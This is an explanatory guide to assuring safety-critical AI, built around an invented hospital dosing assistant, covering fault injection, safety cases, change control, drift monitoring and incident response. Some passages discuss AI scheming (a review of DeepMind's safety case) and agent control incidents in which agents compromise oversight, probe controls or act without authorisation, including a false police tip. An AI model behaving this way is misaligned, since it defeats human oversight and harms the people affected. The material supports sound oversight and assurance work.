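| The camera image freezes | The marking disappears within 1.2 seconds | Every frozen frame looks like a valid runway |
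| The reported position jumps by 500 m | The detector becomes unavailable | The domain monitor relies on a single position source |
| The monitor crashes | The marking disappears | Nothing is left to raise the alarm |
| The marking moves to a taxiway at 76 m | The aircraft stops descending by 60 m | The response works, but too slowly |
| No fault | The landing continues | The fallback interrupts normal flights |

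The third test needs a design such as the "heartbeat" signals that Hobbs and colleagues mention, which a component sends regularly while it is working. If the display stops receiving the monitor's heartbeat, it should remove the marking automatically.

Testers should inject faults at the worst moment as well as at convenient ones, and combine faults that could share a cause. A power failure, for example, might stop both the detector and its backup. Testers should also feed the system wrong information, since the Cruise taxi acted on a wrong classification. For a driverless car, they could place a dummy under the vehicle, report a side impact to the system and check that the car stays still.

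If people are part of the fallback, the tests have to include them. The hospital could send practice questions to the duty pharmacist at 3 a.m., switch off the pharmacist's phone in another trial, and time how long each question takes to reach somebody who can answer it. As in the simulated night shift, staff may behave differently if they know about the test, so at least some trials should be unannounced. Testers should use invented patients and make sure a real question can always interrupt the exercise.

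## Approving release and controlling later changes

After testing, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies releasing the system. NIST includes this decision in its *manage* function. Safety engineers usually present the evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

### A safety case for the dosing assistant

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case. Its six stages are setting the scope, deriving the model's safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. Each stage produces evidence and the part of the safety argument that relies on it.

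AMLAS suits the runway detector because the detector's engineers train the model themselves. A hospital that buys a language model rarely sees the supplier's training records, so its safety case depends more on tests of the finished assistant.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also requires a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address but lets the developer set the pass criteria. It adds *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim in the case is still true.

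The dosing assistant's top claim might read: "Model version 4, used with edition 17 of the drug guide, will let an average of at most one dangerous dose a year reach a patient. This claim covers 12 months of use, with the assistant answering up to 200 questions a day about adult doses from trained staff on four general wards." The assistant and the results below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
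|---|---|---|
| The written domain matches what staff ask | Two pharmacists sorted 200 real questions the same way | Habits may change after the first months |
| The guide is correct and current | Pharmacists' signatures and file hashes | Errors that the pharmacists missed |
| At most 1 answer in 7,300 is dangerous | No dangerous answer to 21,868 questions drawn at random from the wards | Few questions about rare drugs |
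| Staff catch nine in ten dangerous answers | Nurses noticed 30 of 40 planted answers | The result is below the claim |
| A pharmacist replies in time when the assistant declines | Unannounced trials at night | Both pharmacists may be busy at once |
| The hospital will notice if a claim stops being true | Weekly checks of the log | Nobody has seen the checks catch a real fault |

The fourth claim fails. At the measured catch rate of 75%, about 2.5 dangerous doses a year would reach patients.

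The hospital's medication safety committee could ask for more tests, but the assistant would now need an error rate of 1 in 18,250, and showing that would take about 54,700 questions without a dangerous answer. The committee could instead release the assistant only on two wards whose staff together ask no more than 80 questions a day, and rewrite the top claim to match. At that volume, the existing evidence supports a limit of four dangerous answers a year, one of which would get past staff.

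NIST also asks organisations to document *residual risk*, meaning all unmitigated risk, and to mark which parts they have accepted or transferred to others. The committee should sign a record listing these risks, the approved versions, the wards, the expiry date and the people who can suspend the assistant.

### What an independent reviewer should look for

A reviewer should check whether evidence supports every word of the top claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It said this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness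 (a grasp of its own circumstances), and that the model lacked at least one.

The reviewers found the top claim much broader than DeepMind seemed to intend, because it covered severe harm in general rather than only harm from a misaligned model. DeepMind left it unclear whether human misuse or honest mistakes counted. It also had not defined "severe harm" in the case or said whether "the model" included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

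One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes.

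The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case would stay valid, because it relied on the absence of some abilities that DeepMind was trying to improve. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment, so some of the gaps may be in what DeepMind published rather than in its internal work.

The same checks would expose weak points in the hospital's case. A reviewer might ask whether the question sample came from all the approved wards, and whether "the assistant" means the model alone or the model with its form, search and claim check. The reviewer should also recalculate the catch rate, because 30 out of 40 is a small sample and the true rate could be as low as about 61% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the safe number of questions would fall from 80 a day to about 50.

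### Criticism of safety cases

Leveson, the developer of STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for and favour evidence that it is. People doing hazard analysis look for ways the system could hurt somebody, which draws their attention to evidence that it is unsafe.

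Supporters of safety cases reply that the method can include a search for contrary evidence. The DeepMind reviewers used Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers list *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail. They also built counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. They credit this structured approach with revealing important problems, although each of them had first read the case without using it and noted concerns.

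Another criticism is that safety cases become paperwork. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended making them shorter and more practical, and calling them "risk cases".

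A hospital can check whether its safety case was only paperwork by asking which decisions changed because of it. In the example, the hospital halved the number of wards because of its safety case.

### Changes that invalidate an approval

The approval applies to the system the hospital tested, with the people who used it in the test. The table shows what to retest after common changes.

| Change | Why earlier results may not apply | What to retest |
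|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any answer can change | The whole random sample, refusals, faults and monitor thresholds |
| Altered instructions to the model | Wording that fixes one answer can spoil another | The whole random sample and the refusals |
| Revised drug guide | The assistant may find an old or neighbouring entry | Every changed entry, drugs with similar names, and the whole sample if the layout changes |
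| New equipment | A new camera changes the image, and a smaller screen can hide the patient group | Old and new cameras on the same approaches, or nurses' reading of the new screen |
| Different population | The mix of cases and the right answers may differ | A new sample from that population, and how well its staff catch errors |
| New purpose | The hazards differ | Everything, starting with the intended use |

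The hospital can rerun the 21,868 questions after each small edit by storing them with the pharmacists' approved answers and having software repeat the test overnight. It should group minor edits into a monthly release and replace some of the stored questions with each release.

Use for a new purpose is the easiest change to miss, because nobody has to install anything. Suppose nurses start asking the assistant whether two drugs interact, and it sometimes answers. After a few months, the ward's managers may treat this as a feature. The only sign may be in the log, where a pharmacist could see that interaction questions have grown from 1% to 10% of the total.

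#### Models that the supplier controls

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change it without any action by the hospital. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March 2023 version to 51% for the June version. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. A newer version can therefore be worse at a particular job even if it is better overall.

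The hospital should use a fixed, dated version and set the assistant to stop if the supplier reports a different one. Its contract should require notice before the supplier retires a version, require a period when both the old and new versions are available, and bar the supplier from training on the hospital's test questions. Participants in a 2026 NIST workshop also wanted contracts to cover notice of incidents and each vendor's responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

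While both versions are available, the hospital can run its stored questions through the new one. Suppose the new answers match the approved ones on drug, dose, route, frequency and patient group for 21,400 of the 21,868 questions. Pharmacists then have to examine only the other 468. If the supplier withdraws the old model before they finish, staff should go back to searching the guide, because the supplier's timetable doesn't show that the replacement is safe.

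A hospital could avoid forced updates by running an open model on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain and secure them itself.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

US law usually requires a new submission to the FDA when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the agency approve planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

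A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and update procedure for each change.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release a change listed in the plan without a new submission, but only if it follows the protocol and the new version meets every pass mark.

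For example, a plan for retinal screening software might allow retraining on more images from the same camera if sensitivity on a new test set stays above 85%. The plan could not allow the software to become a glaucoma test, because changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use. The guidance also recommends limiting plans to specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, so replacing a language model with whatever the supplier offers next would be a poor candidate.

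The plan determines what the manufacturer has to send to the FDA, but each hospital still has to check whether the new version works for its own patients.

### Widening the domain in stages

*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from five countries advised organisations to deploy AI agents incrementally and keep reassessing them. The dosing assistant could be deployed in the following stages.

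| Stage | Entry criteria | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trial on real questions, with answers that nobody on the ward sees | The assistant passes in simulation | End the trial |
| Two general wards, up to 80 questions a day | The committee approves the safety case | Switch off the ward logins and search the guide |
| Four general wards, up to 200 questions a day | At most one dangerous dose a year at the higher volume, using the measured catch rate | Return to two wards |
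| Adults on dialysis in those wards | A separate sample of dialysis questions, marked by kidney specialists | Reject dialysis questions on the form |

If the first year passes without a dangerous answer, the hospital still needs about 32,800 more questions without one to support 200 questions a day at a catch rate of 75%. At 80 questions a day, that takes 410 days, during which pharmacists must mark every answer and nobody may change the system.

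Improving the catch rate is quicker. If nurses catch all 29 planted wrong answers after new training, the hospital can be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten, and the original limit of 1 in 7,300 is enough. The trial has to resemble ordinary work, with a researcher ready to step in before anybody prepares the drug.

Every rollback plan depends on people who can still do the job without the assistant, so nurses should look up some doses by hand each month.

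### Detecting drift

The assistant's performance can also decline when nobody has changed the system. NIST calls this *drift*. In early 2020, Covid-19 changed the mix of patients in US hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), by Wong and colleagues, reports that daily alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43% while the number of patients in these hospitals fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

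The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it considered so many of those alerts spurious, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021). Some of the alerts may have been right, because severe Covid-19 can cause sepsis.

#### A worked control limit

Staff can use a control limit to see when a weekly count has moved further than chance would normally explain. Suppose the dosing assistant is running on four wards, receives 1,400 questions a week, and has been passing 5% of them, an average of 70 a week, to pharmacists. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √(1,400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 8.2.

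Engineers commonly set the limits three standard deviations from the average, which here gives about 45.5 and 94.5. The hospital would investigate any week with 95 or more withheld answers, or 45 or fewer. A low count can be the more dangerous sign because the assistant may have started answering questions it should refuse.

The weekly share would cross these limits by chance about once in seven years. If the true share rose to 7%, each week would have a 64% chance of crossing the upper limit, but at 6% the chance would be only 12%. A slow rise could therefore go unnoticed for two months, so the hospital should also watch for a run of weeks above the average. The share varies more from week to week than the formula assumes, because one unusual patient can lead to 20 similar questions. The hospital can use a few months of its own records to work out how much wider the limits need to be.

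Wrong doses themselves are too rare for a chart like this. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a week's 1,400 answers would include an average of 1.4 wrong doses, and an alarm set three standard deviations above that average would sound at five. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would sound in only about 15% of weeks, even if pharmacists marked every answer.

The log should also record every attempt to use the assistant outside its domain, with the ward and the type of question. To find attempts the software failed to recognise, pharmacists can read a random 50 accepted questions each week. Repeating a fixed set of test questions every night helps to separate causes, because a change in the test results means the system has changed. If only the ward's figures change, that suggests a change in the patients or the staff.

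#### How often anyone checks

Studies of medical AI suggest that many organisations do much less than this. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 FDA-authorised devices. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices, and only 9% of their summaries reported a prospective study for surveillance after approval. Makers may have done work that the summaries leave out, but hospitals cannot rely on evidence they have not seen when choosing a product.

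Hospitals check their models more often than those figures might suggest, but many still do not. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which about 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had evaluated them for bias. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports. A single evaluation at installation would also not have caught the change in 2020.

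### Responding to incidents

If a nurse reports that the assistant stated an adult dose for a child, the hospital should treat the child first, switch off the affected function, and save the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and all version numbers. These records are needed because investigators may be unable to reproduce the error later, as ExecutiveGov noted. Pharmacists should then search the log for other patients who could have received a wrong dose because of the same fault.

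If the assistant is a medical device under US law, the hospital has to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death the assistant may have caused. It has to report serious injuries to the manufacturer. *Near-misses*, such as a wrong dose that a nurse caught, usually fall outside these duties, but they are more common and reveal the same faults.

#### The October 2026 practices for AI agents

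On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published federal guidance on incidents with AI agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. They would not cover the dosing assistant, which only answers questions, but several would suit the hospital's guide-editing agent.

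The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of it or the operator's limits on its task. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The hospital should record both kinds of action, because a wrong dose in the guide is equally dangerous whichever kind caused it.

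The table combines the agencies' text with details from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The last column is an illustration.

| Stage | Advice | Guide-editing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access and communication, hold drills, and expect agents to find weaknesses in the controls | Security staff try to reach the published guide through the agent's login |
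| Detect | Define each agent's limits and place decoys outside them | Any edit to a fictitious drug page raises an alarm |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, and have a shutdown policy that covers failed monitors | The login stops working if the activity log stops |
| Recover | Check monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting | Staff plant a forbidden edit and confirm that the software blocks it |
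| Report | Contact affected parties, notify government, and inform the public where appropriate | The pharmacy warns every ward that could have used the altered entry |

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also say organisations should start or resume such work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. They let each organisation decide what level is acceptable, as NIST's framework does.

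In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga criticised the practices. He counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and wrote that about half reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in the subject. The practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them, but give those parties little help in protecting themselves.

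His article also cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A hospital that deletes patients' exact weights after 30 days, as in the earlier privacy example, could not fully investigate an error discovered that late. It could keep the exact weights longer in the restricted file, or delete them only after pharmacists have reviewed that month's doses.

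#### NIST's plans

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on 2 November, introduces Internal Report 8621, which came from a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reported that NIST is considering one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would matter more for the dosing assistant, which can state a dangerous dose even when no one is attacking it.

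NIST also plans to examine how organisations should log AI activity and share information about incidents. Participants pointed out that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information. The plans have no deadlines, so a hospital that releases an assistant now has to write its own procedure.

### Suspension and withdrawal

The approval should state when the hospital will suspend the assistant. The hospital might do so if any dangerous dose reaches a patient, an unapproved model version is in use, logging fails, or the assistant stays outside the control limits for two weeks. Suspension should take effect before the investigation starts, and the committee should lift it only after the assistant passes the relevant tests again.

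Withdrawal is permanent and can happen without an accident. The supplier may retire the model, the repair may cost more than the assistant saves, or a better search page may make the assistant unnecessary. The hospital then has to close every login, remove links from ward computers and old training material, tell staff what to use instead, and keep the records for as long as a patient might need an explanation. If the hospital withdrew the assistant because of a fault, pharmacists also have to contact anyone whose treatment may still depend on one of the assistant's answers.
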